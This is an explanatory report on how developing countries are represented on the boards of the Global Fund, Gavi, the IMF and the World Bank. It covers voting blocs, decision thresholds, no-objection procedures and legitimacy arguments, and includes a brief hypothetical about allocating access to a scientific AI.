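# Representation of developing countries on boards that allocate global health and scientific resources

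## What these boards decide and how countries can be represented

Several international institutions ration things that poorer countries need and cannot easily buy, such as vaccines, medicines and emergency loans. Each has a board of representatives from governments, and sometimes other organisations, that decides how much there is to share out and on what terms. The countries that supply the money are mostly rich, while those that need it are mostly low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), meaning those below the World Bank's high-income threshold, and especially low-income countries (LICs), the poorest group among them.

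The countries that provide most of the money these boards allocate are rarely the ones that receive it. In the latest funding round of the Global Fund, which pays for work against three infectious diseases, the United States pledged $4.6 billion of the $12.64 billion total, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge*. South Africa, Nigeria and Uganda together pledged $44.6 million, about a third of one per cent. Yet Africa receives more than 70% of the Fund's money, say the African Constituencies, the two groups of African countries with seats on its Board. If donors made all the decisions, the people affected in other countries would have no way to correct their mistakes. But donors give voluntarily, and funding would soon fall if they had no say. A board therefore has to divide authority between donors and recipients.

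### Four institutions and what they allocate

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, created in 2002, pools money from many donors and invests up to $5 billion a year in more than 100 LMICs. Most of the money comes from governments, and KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, puts the US share at 33%. According to the Global Fund's *Government and Public Donors*, a government cannot reserve its contribution for a particular country or programme, so the Board decides how to divide the money.

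Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, launched in 2000, helps poor countries buy vaccines and deliver them to children. According to KFF's *The U.S. Government and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (2026), 54 countries were eligible in 2025, all with a national income of $1,820 per person or less. The poorest pay 20 cents towards the cost of each dose. Governments and private donors have contributed about four-fifths of Gavi's funding. The largest government donors have been the United Kingdom, the United States and Norway, and the largest private donor has been the Gates Foundation.

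The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to member governments that cannot meet their payments abroad, usually on condition that they change their economic policies. Any member may borrow, and Greece and Ireland did so in 2010, but most borrowers are LMICs. The money comes mainly from the members. Each is assigned a quota, which is its financial share and also determines most of its votes.

The World Bank lends for development, including roads, schools, power grids and health systems. One arm lends mainly to middle-income governments, using money it borrows from investors against its members' capital. Another arm, the International Development Association, gives grants and low-interest loans to the poorest countries, and donor governments replenish its funds every few years.

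These boards mostly set totals, rules and conditions, rather than choosing which clinic gets a box of test kits. At its July 2026 meeting, for example, Gavi's board kept its target of reaching 500 million more children by 2030, adopted new policies on countries' vaccine budgets and on what countries must pay towards vaccination campaigns, and backed a $250 million reserve for unforeseen needs in fragile states (Gavi, 2026). Such decisions may affect a country for years even if the minutes never name it.

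### The parts of a board

How much say a country has depends on who gets a seat, how the board weights votes, what threshold a decision needs, and which decisions the board delegates. Any of the last three can cancel out the influence a seat gives, and they are easier to overlook because they are less visible.

Few boards have room for every country, so countries share seats. A group of countries or organisations that shares one seat is called a constituency. On the Global Fund's Board, the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom each have their own seat, while 22 countries of Eastern and Southern Africa share one. As the Global Fund's *Members* shows, each constituency is headed by one person, with an alternate. For Eastern and Southern Africa, these are currently South Africa's deputy health minister and a senior Tanzanian health official. Charities, companies and people living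 with HIV, tuberculosis or malaria also have seats.

Some boards also group their seats into voting blocs and count each bloc's votes separately. The Global Fund has two blocs of ten seats each, one for donors and one for implementers, meaning the governments and organisations that use a fund's money to run programmes.

A board can give every seat one vote or give some members more votes than others. At the IMF and the World Bank, most votes depend on members' financial contributions, but every member also receives the same number of basic votes. Basic votes make up only 5.5% of the World Bank's total, according to *World Bank Shareholding Review must deliver a better deal for African governments*, a critical analysis by the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors both institutions. Divided among more than 190 members, that is less than 0.03% each, so a great many small countries would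 have to vote together for their basic votes to have much effect.

A decision threshold is the share or number of votes that a proposal needs to pass, and it can matter more than how votes are weighted. If a proposal needs *t*% of all votes, any member with more than (100 − *t*)% has a veto, meaning it can block the proposal alone. The United States holds a little over 15% of the votes at the World Bank. Changing the Bank's founding treaty requires 85%, so the United States can block any change, although the treaty gives no country a veto by name. It cannot block ordinary business alone, because that requires only a simple majority. Blocs can also hold vetoes where a proposal must win in each bloc separately, as at the Global Fund, even though no member of the bloc could block the proposal alone.

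Delegation is the part of these boards' work that outsiders notice least. The Global Fund's *2026–2028 Allocation Period* (2026), a paper for the Board's February 2026 meeting, shows how it works. In November 2024, the Board approved a method for dividing money among countries. A year later, its Audit and Finance Committee recommended a total, the Fund's staff adjusted the figure as pledges changed, and the Board approved $10.78 billion. The method then turns that total into an amount for each country. Anyone who wanted a larger share for a particular region therefore had to win that argument 15 months before the vote on the total, when nobody knew how much money there would be. In December 2025, committee members expressed concern about a planned 6.6% cut in country allocations, to $11.11 billion. The final figure was even lower because pledges had fallen.

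Boards often decide small matters by a no-objection procedure, under which a proposal passes unless a stated number of members object. In June 2026 Gavi's Governance Committee used one to recommend new Board members, including a representative for a constituency of countries in the Americas and Europe. The procedure saves time but favours members with enough staff to read everything before the deadline, since silence counts as agreement.

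### Two kinds of legitimacy

These boards cannot force governments to comply with their decisions. A government that thinks a decision is unfair can delay carrying it out, leave, or stop paying, so a board needs its members to accept decisions they would not have chosen. Legitimacy is whatever justifies that acceptance.

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Fritz Scharpf (1998) distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy, drawing on Abraham Lincoln's phrases "government by the people" and "government for the people". Input legitimacy rests on participation, so people should comply with a decision because it came from their own expressed preferences. Output legitimacy rests on results, so people should comply because the decision serves their common interest and solves problems they could not solve separately. The Global Fund makes an input claim when it gives implementers as many votes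 as donors. Gavi can make an output claim, since it reports having helped to immunise more than 1.2 billion children and avert more than 20 million deaths. A health ministry with no influence over Gavi's Board might still accept the Board's decisions because of these results.

Input and output legitimacy can conflict. Scharpf observed that rule by consensus does very well on input, because people who have consented to a decision can hardly complain about the result. But where interests conflict, seeking a decision that everyone accepts may produce no effective decision. Majority rule gets more done, but its decisions must be justified to those who were outvoted. Scharpf argues that they have reason to accept defeat only if the majority gives some weight to their welfare, and that they can trust it to do so only where both sides see themselves as one community.

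Scharpf was writing about democratic states and the European Union, so applying his argument to a fund or a bank takes some care. A sense of common fate might reconcile a Norwegian to losing a Norwegian election, but Ghana and Norway do not share one. That makes simple majority rule harder to justify on an international board than in a parliament, and it is one reason for blocs and high voting thresholds. On the other hand, a fund cannot coerce anyone, and a country may turn down a grant. But that freedom is only formal for a government that relies on the Global Fund for its HIV drugs.

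In later work Scharpf went further and gave output legitimacy priority, arguing that authority exists mainly to deal with problems that individuals and voluntary cooperation leave unsolved. If he is right, a perfectly representative board that cannot make decisions has failed at its more important task. This does not mean that results can replace participation indefinitely. Results vary from year to year, and a board whose legitimacy rests only on them has little to fall back on when money runs short.

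Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued that input and output leave out what happens between them, and added "throughput", meaning how efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation the internal process is. At the World Bank, for example, one African director speaks for 23 countries and has to review the same documents, under the same deadlines, as a director who speaks for one. The 23 countries therefore get less out of their shared seat than a single country would.

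### Three principles for dividing votes

Most arguments over votes appeal to the equality of states, contribution, or stake in the outcome. People who disagree about a voting rule often disagree about which of these principles should come first.

The United Nations General Assembly treats states as equals and gives each member one vote. The best argument for this rule is that an equal vote needs no measurement and nobody can buy it. Any other rule requires a formula, over which powerful countries tend to have the most influence. A small state also takes on the same legal obligations as a large one when it joins, so it has a fair claim to the same vote. However, the rule ignores population. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, would count for as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and a majority of states could contain a small minority of the people a decision affects.

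According to the contribution principle, those who pay more should have more say. Gratitude is a weak basis for this. The better argument looks forward: the pool is voluntary, donors answer to their own taxpayers, and a donor with some control over its money is likelier to give it. The Global Fund's Board reasoned in this way in its *Guidance for Board Seat Allocation for Public Donors* (2008), which called for seats among donor governments to depend mainly on how much they give, partly in order to encourage larger and more timely payments. Gavi's donors follow a similar practice. The United States lost its place on Gavi's Board because it had made no pledge for the current period, as a spokesperson told the development news outlet Devex in *Scoop*. (In July 2026 Gavi announced that Washington intended to release $600 million after all.)

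Some donors may give only if they have influence over the money, but a board seat does not guarantee that they will maintain their contributions. France has its own seat at the Global Fund and still cut its pledge by 58% in the latest round, citing its budget deficit.

The third principle gives votes to those with most at stake. Scharpf's work offers a reason for it, although he was not discussing funds. He pointed out that when the German central bank set interest rates, it could affect unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised the choice. Authority is easier to justify when the people who decide also live with the result. They may also be better informed, since a health ministry learns that a programme is failing before any donor does. The Bretton Woods Project applies the principle to the World Bank, where high-income countries hold more than 60% of the votes and the borrowers,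 whom decisions affect most, hold the rest. The African Constituencies make the same case at the Global Fund, where their 46 countries receive most of the money but hold only two of the twenty votes.

Donors can object that recipients who vote on grants to themselves have an interest in larger grants and looser conditions. Stake is also hard to measure. Money received, deaths from a disease and the number of people in poverty would each rank countries differently, and each government would have a preferred measure. These problems do not defeat the principle of representation by stake, but they help to explain why boards tend to combine it with others. The DCNGO Delegation, which represents charities from developing countries at the Global Fund, describes the Board there as designed for equality between those who contribute most of the money and those who run the programmes. This design gives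 equal weight to contribution and stake, and no direct role to the equality of states.

The same problem could arise for a scientific AI, a powerful AI that answers scientific questions but does not pursue goals of its own. Access could be scarce if hard questions take a lot of computing. The AI's answers could lead to new drugs or crops, but some could also help people make weapons. A single company or state might control the system, which would put it in the position donors are in now and most other countries in the position of recipients. An allocation body, a hypothetical institution that would decide who may ask the AI which questions, would have to give both sides a reason to accept its decisions.

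## Equal voting blocs for donors and recipients at the Global Fund

Of the four institutions, the Global Fund comes closest to giving donors and recipients equal power. Its bylaws (Global Fund, 2022), last amended in May 2022, give each of the twenty voting members one vote. They also require two-thirds of the donor bloc and two-thirds of the implementer bloc to agree before a disputed proposal passes.

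### Who sits in each bloc

Eight of the twenty seats belong to donor governments and seven to developing countries. Of those seven, Africa has two and each of the World Health Organization's other five regions has one. The other five go to a charity from a developing country, a charity from a developed country, business, private foundations, and people who live with HIV or come from a community affected by tuberculosis or malaria.

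Business and foundations vote with the donors, and the charities and communities vote with the developing countries. With the constituencies that the Global Fund currently lists, the blocs look like this:

| Donor bloc | Implementer bloc |
|---|---|
| Canada, Switzerland and Australia | Eastern and Southern Africa |
| European Commission, Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain | West and Central Africa |
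| France | Eastern Europe and Central Asia |
| Germany | Eastern Mediterranean |
| Japan and South Korea | Latin America and the Caribbean |
| Point Seven (a group that includes Sweden and Denmark) | South East Asia |
| United Kingdom | Western Pacific |
| United States | Communities |
| Private foundations | Developing-country charities |
| Private sector | Developed-country charities |

Although the two blocs have equal votes, poorer countries' regional seats make up seven of the twenty voting seats, or 35%. One of the other three implementer seats belongs to charities from rich countries. Governments do not always fill the regional seats, because each constituency decides how to choose its representative. Nigeria's health minister currently represents West and Central Africa, but an independent consultant represents Latin America and the Caribbean, and a health programme manager at a theatre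 company represents the Western Pacific. The bylaws require all of them to represent their constituencies and also to act in the best interests of the Fund.

The board also has eight non-voting members: the Chair, the Vice-Chair, the Executive Director, the World Health Organization, the United Nations AIDS programme (UNAIDS), the World Bank (which holds the Fund's money as trustee), a constituency of partner organisations such as the Stop TB Partnership, and a constituency of smaller public donors.

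The Chair and Vice-Chair have no vote and serve in a personal capacity, but between meetings they can together take any decision they consider too urgent for the normal procedures. If they disagree, the Chair decides. They must then tell the Board immediately and explain why the matter could not wait. Both blocs therefore have reason to care who holds the chair, and under the bylaws the two posts alternate between the blocs every three years. In October 2026 Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway, became Chair. The new Vice-Chair, Javier Hourcade Bellocq, has worked in the Communities and the Latin American constituencies.

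The May 2022 amendment lengthened the terms of these two posts from two years to three, according to a later Global Fund summary of past decisions. The rules on blocs and voting seem to have stayed the same since then. No further amendment appears in the Global Fund's *Annual Report on Status of Board Decisions* (2026), which covers November 2024 to January 2026, or in its *Report of the Coordinating Group & the Board Leadership* (2026), which continues the list to June.

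### From consensus to a vote

The Board must first try to reach consensus. If "all practical efforts" fail, any voting member may call for a vote, and the proposal then needs the support of two-thirds of the members present in each bloc. When all members are present, that means seven of the ten votes in each bloc, so four members of either bloc can defeat a proposal. A proposal supported by all ten donors and six implementers would fail, even with sixteen of the twenty votes. If the Board counted all the votes together, a two-thirds rule would require fourteen, and the ten donors would need only four implementers to join them.

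Because the rule counts members present, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, while an absence can reduce the number of votes needed. The Board can do business once a majority of each bloc is present, along with the Chair or the Vice-Chair. If only six members of a bloc attend, four votes are enough for the bloc to approve a proposal and three are enough to block it. Five members of a bloc can also stop a meeting by staying away, although they could defeat any proposal by attending and voting against it.

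No member has a veto, because blocking a proposal takes four votes from the same bloc. The United States therefore needs three other members of the donor bloc, whereas at the World Bank it can block a treaty change alone. In the implementer bloc, the two African members need two others. The three members representing charities and communities need one regional member, so they cannot block a proposal that all seven regions support. In the donor bloc, the business and foundation members need two governments.

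In February 2026 the Board overruled its largest donor, the United States, by approving $260 million for "catalytic investments", which fund priorities that grants to single countries do not cover well. The Global Fund's *Meeting Report, 54th Board Meeting* (2026) records one vote against, from the United States. Djoko Kamgain (2026), in *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting*, connected the objection to the American administration's dislike of advocacy for groups at high risk of infection, some of which this money pays for. The explanation is plausible, though it comes from a journalist relying partly on anonymous sources.

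A donor government that loses a vote can still apply pressure by paying late or pledging less in the next round. The Fund cannot borrow to pay for grants, so it depends on donors paying their pledges on time. Implementers have no comparable means of pressure outside the boardroom, so the power to block a decision with four votes matters more to them than to donors.

### How often the Board votes

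There seems to be no published count of formal votes, but open division looks rare. Three of the four decisions in February 2026 were unanimous, although two of those concerned only the agenda and the choice of rapporteur. The package of policies for the 2026–2028 grants also passed unanimously in November 2024, according to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 52nd Global Fund Board Meeting*. The Global Fund counted 45 Board decisions between November 2024 and January 2026. Its system calls for an explanatory note wherever the Board rejected a proposal or someone withdrew it, and none of the decisions it lists has such a note. (The list leaves out the details of individual funding requests.)

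The voting rule makes blocking so easy that only about 3% of proposals would pass if every member voted yes or no at random. Proposals do better than that in practice because members and staff settle most disagreements beforehand. The catalytic investments had already gone through the Strategy Committee, and the Board held a separate call on a proposed procurement policy before its July 2026 meeting. The Global Fund Advocates Network notes in its guide for observers (GFAN, 2025) that some disputes still come up during meetings and need a vote.

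Near-unanimous votes are weak evidence of agreement, because staff who know that four members of either bloc can defeat a proposal will try to write one that no such group wants to defeat. The minutes record the resulting proposals but include little about what the staff dropped or whose objections counted most.

Equal voting blocs protect implementers less when the Board advises instead of voting, as it does on some of the largest decisions. In May 2025, as foreign aid fell sharply, the Fund began cutting $1.4 billion from countries' existing budgets. GFAN (2025), which attended that month's Board meeting as an observer, reported that members gave the staff "clear input and guidance" but took unusually few formal decisions, which left outsiders with less insight than usual into the reasoning.

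### When silence counts as a yes

The Board may also act by a no-objection procedure, often by email. An ordinary proposal then passes unless four members of one bloc object. A member who has received proper notice counts as having taken part, even if the message was never opened.

Four members of either bloc can block a proposal to fund a grant, but a proposal to refuse funding passes unless four members of each bloc object. If the staff recommend against renewing a country's grant, for example, four members of the implementer bloc can block that recommendation only if four members of the donor bloc also object.

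The rule partly addresses the worry that recipients will vote money to themselves, since they cannot keep a grant without support from donors. Although it treats the two blocs identically, in practice it favours donors, because implementers will seldom want to refuse a grant that donors are happy to pay for. It also places the burden on the country about to lose its money, which has to win support from both blocs before a deadline.

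In *Casting a Vote Against (Some) Electronic Voting*, written for Aidspan, an organisation that monitors the Fund, Garmaise described how the Board used email to refuse second-phase funding for a tuberculosis grant in Sri Lanka and an HIV grant in Zanzibar. Some delegations opposed each refusal, but too few to block it. Garmaise's main complaint was that a delegation gave its reasons only in the email that registered its objection, when others might already have made up their minds. At a meeting, delegations would have heard both sides and questioned the staff before deciding. He proposed allowing about a week to exchange opinions before the vote, or holding a conference call, and argued that the Board should never refuse funding on a no-objection basis.

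Garmaise did not report how many delegations objected or which blocs they came from, so the requirement for objections from both sides may not have decided either case. But his point about timing does not depend on those details, because eight objections are much harder to gather when delegations have no chance to confer. The current bylaws still contain the eight-objection rule.

### A way out of deadlock for one decision

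The Board has to appoint an Executive Director even if the blocs disagree, so it has agreed a procedure for this decision alone, set out in a paper for the February meeting (Global Fund, 2026). Members rank the candidates in secret, giving five points to their first choice, three to their second and one to their third. The candidate with the fewest points drops out after each round. When one candidate remains, the Board votes yes or no, and the candidate needs the usual two-thirds of each bloc.

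If the vote fails, the threshold falls in stages. The candidate can next win with two-thirds of the Board and a simple majority of each bloc, then with two-thirds of the Board regardless of bloc, and finally with more than half of the Board. If all ten members of the donor bloc want the same person, they need seven implementers to agree in the first vote, then six, then four, and finally one.

The falling threshold is formally fair, since either bloc could use it against the other. In effect it removes each bloc's veto, which benefits whichever bloc is more united. Members who know that the threshold will fall also have less reason to hold out. The Board approved the procedure in 2017, before that year's selection, so that nobody could tailor the rules to a candidate. The bylaws mention no such exception to the two-thirds rule, so the procedure's authority seems to rest on this prior agreement.

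In October 2026 the Board chose Mark Dybul from five finalists (Global Fund, 2026). The ballots are secret, so outsiders cannot use them to tell whether the Board needed the ladder.

### How a grant gets its money

In November 2024 the Board approved a formula that bases each country's funding for each disease on how much of the disease the country has and how much it can afford to contribute. The Board also sets how the total is divided among HIV, tuberculosis and malaria as part of the formula.

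The Board set aside $260 million of the $10.78 billion total for 2026–2028 for catalytic investments, which left $10.52 billion. It then added 2.5%, bringing the countries' allocations to $10.783 billion. The Fund thus promised slightly more than it expected to have, and it plans to cover the difference with money that becomes available during the period.

The staff then adjust the results for circumstances the formula leaves out. This time the Board let them move up to 2% of the money for countries between diseases to meet urgent malaria needs. They moved about 1%, or roughly $100 million, because HIV and tuberculosis programmes were short of money too. They also tried to limit the cuts in the poorest and least stable countries.

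Each country next writes a request explaining how it would spend its allocation. The Technical Review Panel, a group of independent experts whom the Board appoints, assesses the request and makes a recommendation. The staff negotiate the grant, and the Board gives final approval. The Global Fund's *Fifty-third Board Meeting* page shows that this approval sets only a ceiling, which the Board will commit in annual instalments if the money is available. The staff may then move money among a country's grants for the same disease, but the Panel must validate any substantial change from what it reviewed.

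This arrangement keeps members from trading votes for grants to their own countries, and it lets experts judge a malaria programme on its merits.

The policies around the formula can matter more than any single grant. According to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026), 61 disease programmes in 35 countries will receive their last Global Fund money during the current period, and a further 21 are due to lose support by the end of the next one. In February 2026, board members discussed the plan to set these end dates, and some worried about its pace in certain regions, but the plan was not among the four decisions they took at that meeting.

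### New donors and tied money

Equal voting blocs make it hard to add new members. The bylaws fix donor governments' seats at eight, and a ninth would upset the balance unless implementers also gained a seat. In November 2017 the Global Fund made room for some new donors by replacing a non-voting seat that it had reserved for a Swiss citizen to meet a requirement of Swiss law (Global Fund 2017). The new non-voting seat is for public donors that have each pledged at least $10 million but belong to no voting constituency. A representative of Qatar's development fund currently holds it.

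The same decision asked the donor bloc to create a way for governments in this seat to gain a vote. Governments that pledged more than a set amount in two successive funding rounds were to join a voting constituency. South Korea moved to a voting constituency with Japan in 2026. The Global Fund's *Constituencies* page had listed Japan alone, but the two countries now share the seat, with a Japanese official as Board member and a South Korean as alternate. Japan therefore shares control of its vote with South Korea, and the total number of votes is still twenty.

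Donors can also gain influence without a seat by giving money for a stated purpose. Governments normally cannot tie their contributions this way, but private donors can, and they committed a record $1.34 billion in the latest round. Country allocations for 2026–2028 are 9.3% below their already reduced level, while tied and catalytic funding is 29.7% higher than originally planned for the previous period. Some members warned in February that private money with conditions could shift the balance of funding away from country allocations.

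In October the Board approved the Malaria Impact Accelerator, which the Global Fund (2026) describes as a way to raise and use substantial additional restricted contributions. The two blocs have equal power over how the Fund spends its common pool, but the donor of a restricted contribution partly decides in advance how that money will be spent. Such contributions may well save lives.

### Reform since 2011

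The Board's most serious crisis came in 2011, when Germany, Sweden and other donors suspended payments after press reports that people had stolen grant money. In November the Board cancelled its next round of grants because it could not pay for them. It also reorganised its committees. Aidspan reported that around the same time the Board decided the Chair and Vice-Chair should have no vote and represent no bloc, and that a second phase of reform would examine the blocs themselves and the size of the constituencies. The Board still has two blocs of ten.

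The audit and ethics committee that the Global Fund set up in 2011 had more independent experts than constituency representatives, and the experts could vote. In 2014 a working group found that the new committees had brought improvements but neglected some tasks, and that nobody was responsible for others. The Global Fund's *Enhanced Governance Structure and Revised Core Documents* describes the design that followed in 2016. The strategy committee and the audit and finance committee each have five voting members from donors and five from implementers, and the ethics and governance committee has three from each. The committees' chairs and independent experts do not vote. In a survey of constituencies, 15 of 19 responses had opposed giving such experts a vote.

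The change gave donors and recipients equal votes in the committees that shape proposals before the Board sees them. It also removed the only voters who belonged to neither side. An evenly split committee can stall, and a committee of representatives may be less willing than outsiders to criticise its members' own organisations. The constituencies evidently preferred these risks to sharing their votes with experts.

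The shortage of money has since revived the argument about how the Board works. The Global Fund reported that before the July 2026 meeting, the group of Board and committee leaders called this "a testing period for Board cohesion". The leaders had limited the size of delegations to save money, then adjusted the limits after constituencies responded.

The Developing Country NGO Delegation reported that members at the meeting agreed the basic model was worth keeping. They wanted shorter agendas, fewer low-value reports and more online work between meetings. Many warned that smaller delegations and more business outside the meeting room could hurt constituencies with few staff.

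Some implementing countries also wanted a wider review of the Board's composition, so that seats would better reflect where the three diseases do the most harm. An extra African seat, for example, would have to come from another region or from the charities and communities, unless donors also received an extra seat. Members supported further work on governance but did not change the seats.

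## Constituency seats and independent members at Gavi

Gavi's Board counts all votes together, without voting blocs. Each member has one vote, whether they represent donors, recipients, UN agencies or vaccine makers, or sit as private individuals representing only themselves. These individuals hold a third of the votes, and poorer countries hold a smaller share than at the Global Fund.

### The 28 seats

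Gavi has 18 seats for representatives of governments and partner organisations, nine for independent individuals and one for its chief executive, who has no vote. Under the Statutes in Gavi's *Review of Statutes and By-Laws* (2017), the seats divide like this:

| Members | Seats | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Developing-country governments | 5 | 18.5% |
| Donor governments | 5 | 18.5% |
| World Health Organization (WHO), UNICEF and World Bank | 3 | 11.1% |
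| Vaccine industry (one seat for manufacturers in industrialised countries, one for those in developing countries) | 2 | 7.4% |
| Gates Foundation | 1 | 3.7% |
| Civil society | 1 | 3.7% |
| Research and technical health institutes | 1 | 3.7% |
| Independent individuals | 9 | 33.3% |
| Chief executive | 1 | none |

At the Global Fund, the regional seats of poorer countries carry 35% of the votes, almost twice as much.

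Donor and developing-country governments have equal numbers of seats in this table, but the Gates Foundation is also a donor. It started Gavi with a $750 million grant and had committed $4.1 billion by mid-2022. According to *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (2025), a chapter in a book on international organisations and business, the foundation has a permanent seat, whereas private foundations at the Global Fund share one seat and choose together who fills it. The chapter argues for Gavi's arrangement on the grounds that other members can hear what the foundation wants and oppose it, which is harder when the foundation gives money directly to a body such as WHO.

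Each developing-country member represents a cluster of countries, and each donor member represents a group built around one "anchor donor". Under Gavi's *Board and Board Committee Operating Procedures* (2020), each group picks its own representative and can replace that person at any time. The Board appoints the group's choice unless the person fails to meet minimum criteria or the group broke its own selection rules.

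### Who can block a decision

A quorum is a majority of the voting members, or 14 of 27. The Board must make "all reasonable efforts" to reach consensus. If it fails, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting. Gavi (2018) kept this rule in the next version of the Statutes. A revision two years later seems to have left it unchanged, since Gavi's *Revision of Statutes and Introduction of Operating Procedures* (2020) lists other articles as the main changes.

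If all 27 members vote, a proposal needs 18 votes to pass, so ten members can block it. The five developing-country governments would therefore need five allies among the donors, agencies, companies and independents to block a proposal. They can block one by themselves only if 14 or fewer members vote. With 15 voting, the other ten can pass it over their objection.

Abstentions do not count at Gavi, so a proposal passes more easily if a member abstains than if that member votes against it. At the Global Fund, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The difference matters to a government that dislikes a proposal but would rather not be seen opposing its donors.

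Donor governments cannot block a decision alone either, even with the Gates Foundation's support. If proposals instead needed two-thirds of a donor-government bloc and two-thirds of a developing-country bloc, each bloc would have to supply four of its five votes. Any two developing-country governments could then block a proposal, whereas under the actual rule they need eight other members to join them. Any two donor governments could also block one, and the other 17 voting members would have to join a bloc or lose their votes. A board that wants UN agencies and vaccine makers to take part in their own right therefore has some reason to prefer counting all votes together.

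Developing-country members have more blocking power outside meetings. Gavi approves its accounts, its minutes and most appointments by a no-objection procedure, in which a single objection within eight business days blocks approval. Any other decision by email needs the written consent of every voting member. At the Global Fund, it takes four members to block an ordinary email decision. Still, a lone objector at Gavi can usually only delay a decision, because the Board can vote on the same proposal at its next meeting.

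### Members who may speak but not vote

Most of Gavi's representative members could gain from its spending. Countries receive vaccines, manufacturers sell them, and WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank receive money to help countries run their programmes. In 2011 the Board asked the manufacturers to leave the room before it discussed whether to pay for vaccines against additional diseases. The manufacturers thought this harsh, because they had information the others needed, such as how long production would take, and because other members also had an interest in the result.

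According to *The Private Sector and Gavi*, Gavi later settled on a rule under which any organisation or constituency that might receive funding as a result of a decision may attend the discussion, make a statement and answer questions, but may not vote.

The Global Fund, by contrast, lets implementers vote on money for themselves and relies on the donor bloc's separate vote as a safeguard. Gavi's rule, read literally, would exclude the five developing-country governments from the votes in which they have most at stake. It is unclear how widely the Board applies the rule to them. Voting on a policy that affects all eligible countries alike may not count as a conflict, but voting on a single country's programme probably would.

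In 2009 Gian Luca Burci, then WHO's legal counsel, described how reluctant international organisations were to equate pursuing their public mandate with a company's interest in profit. A health minister could object on the same principle, because wanting more vaccines for the children of one's country is not much like wanting to sell them.

### What the independent members are for

Gavi's independent members have no professional connection with its work. The Governance Committee nominates them for skills that government representatives may lack, including auditing, investment, law, fundraising and marketing. Until 2009, a board of representatives set Gavi's direction, while a separate board of private individuals in the United States held the money and decided on funding. Gavi then merged the two boards, which probably explains why it has many more independent members than most international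 funds.

The main reason to give independent members votes is that they can vote when others cannot. If the developing-country governments, the three agencies and the two industry members all stood aside from a decision because they might receive money from it, seventeen votes would remain, and the independents would hold nine. Without the independents, the decision would fall to five donor governments, the Gates Foundation, civil society and the research institutes. Expertise alone would not justify giving independent members votes, since an expert can advise without one.

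Independent members can also speak without representing a government. According to Gavi (2025), one member at the December 2025 meeting objected to vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, and indicated that the United States would suspend its funding unless Gavi changed what it bought. Anne Schuchat, the chair of the programme committee, replied that the evidence supports the preservative's safety in multi-dose vials. Schuchat is a former senior official of the American public health agency, but sits on the Board as an individual. A representative whose programmes depended on American money might have found it harder to give that answer.

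The objection to independent members is that they are accountable to nobody outside the board. Existing members appoint them, and removing one requires the agreement of three-quarters of the remaining members. If an independent member votes for a policy that harms Malawi, no Malawian institution can recall that person, whereas a cluster of countries can replace its representative at any time. Independent members represent no country, but their backgrounds still shape their views. Someone who has spent a career in finance in London or New York will bring certain assumptions about risk, and developing countries have asked Gavi to recruit independent members from more varied backgrounds.

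The power of the nine independent members depends on whether the 18 representatives agree. If the representatives vote together, they have exactly the two-thirds majority needed to pass a proposal, and the independents are one vote short of blocking it. When the representatives split, the independents usually decide the outcome. For example, if five developing-country governments oppose a proposal and no other representatives join them, they need five of the nine independents to block it.

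The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, counts the votes of its independent board members separately. Under the articles of association of CEPI (2023), most decisions of its Members Meeting need the support of two-thirds of all members, a majority of the independent board members and a majority of the investors. The independents therefore form something like a voting bloc that can check the investors. Gavi does not count its independents' votes separately, and independents on the Global Fund's committees cannot vote.

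### The Independent Review Committee

A separate group of experts, the Independent Review Committee, judges countries' requests. Gavi's staff propose people with experience of national health programmes, and the Board appoints members from among them. When a country asks Gavi to pay for a new vaccine, the committee assesses whether the country can manage it alongside the vaccines it already gives. If the committee is satisfied, Gavi normally pays for the vaccine and its shipping.

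The committee's advice cannot commit Gavi to spend anything, but in practice it protects countries from having donors judge their requests, and donors from having to refuse a friendly government for political reasons. This protection depends on the Board's willingness to use independent review, which it can suspend. In December 2025 the Board waived review for countries that wanted to reallocate or extend health-system grants the committee had already approved, which seems a reasonable way to help them move to a new funding system.

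It is also hard to find experts with no ties to the countries and agencies they assess. One of the committee's vice-chairs stepped down in late 2025 over conflicts of interest (Gavi, *Governance Committee meeting*, 2026), and its chair, Rose Leke, resigned in February 2026.

### Donor seats follow pledges

Donor governments divide their five seats among themselves according to how much each has committed for the current funding period. Since January 2026 the anchor donors have been the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, the European Commission and Norway. Smaller donors join an anchor donor's group and may supply the alternate, as Canada does for the United Kingdom and Australia for Germany.

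The United States had lost its seat under this rule by January 2026, though it had historically provided about 13% of Gavi's money (Murphy, 2026, *US loses Gavi board seat as funding stalls*). The rule at least prevents a donor from withholding its money while still voting on how Gavi spends everyone else's.

When the State Department agreed in July 2026 to release the withheld $600 million, it said it expected the United States to return to the Board and repeated that it would let none of the money pass through Gavi to WHO, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *USA frigir midler til vaksinealliansen Gavi umiddelbart*. WHO is a voting member of the Board and receives Gavi funding for some of its work, so Washington was in effect setting a condition about another Board member.

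The payment alone did not restore the seat. Donors allocate seats according to commitments for a whole strategy period, the current one running to 2030, and all five seats were taken. An anchor donor would have to give up or share its seat, and the Board would then have to appoint the American representative.

When the Chair closes a session to outsiders, Gavi's procedures still allow other participants to be invited, but the only ones they specify are anchor donors that do not currently hold a seat. They make no similar mention of countries whose incomes have risen too high for Gavi's support, or of cluster members that disagree with their representative.

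### The 2026 evaluation

Developing countries have been asking for a stronger position at Gavi for some time. In a paper on its committees, Gavi (2017) described strengthening their participation as "work in progress". Nine years later the Implementing Country Caucus, which these countries organise themselves, asked for stronger representation on the Board, more leadership posts on its committees and greater diversity among the independent members.

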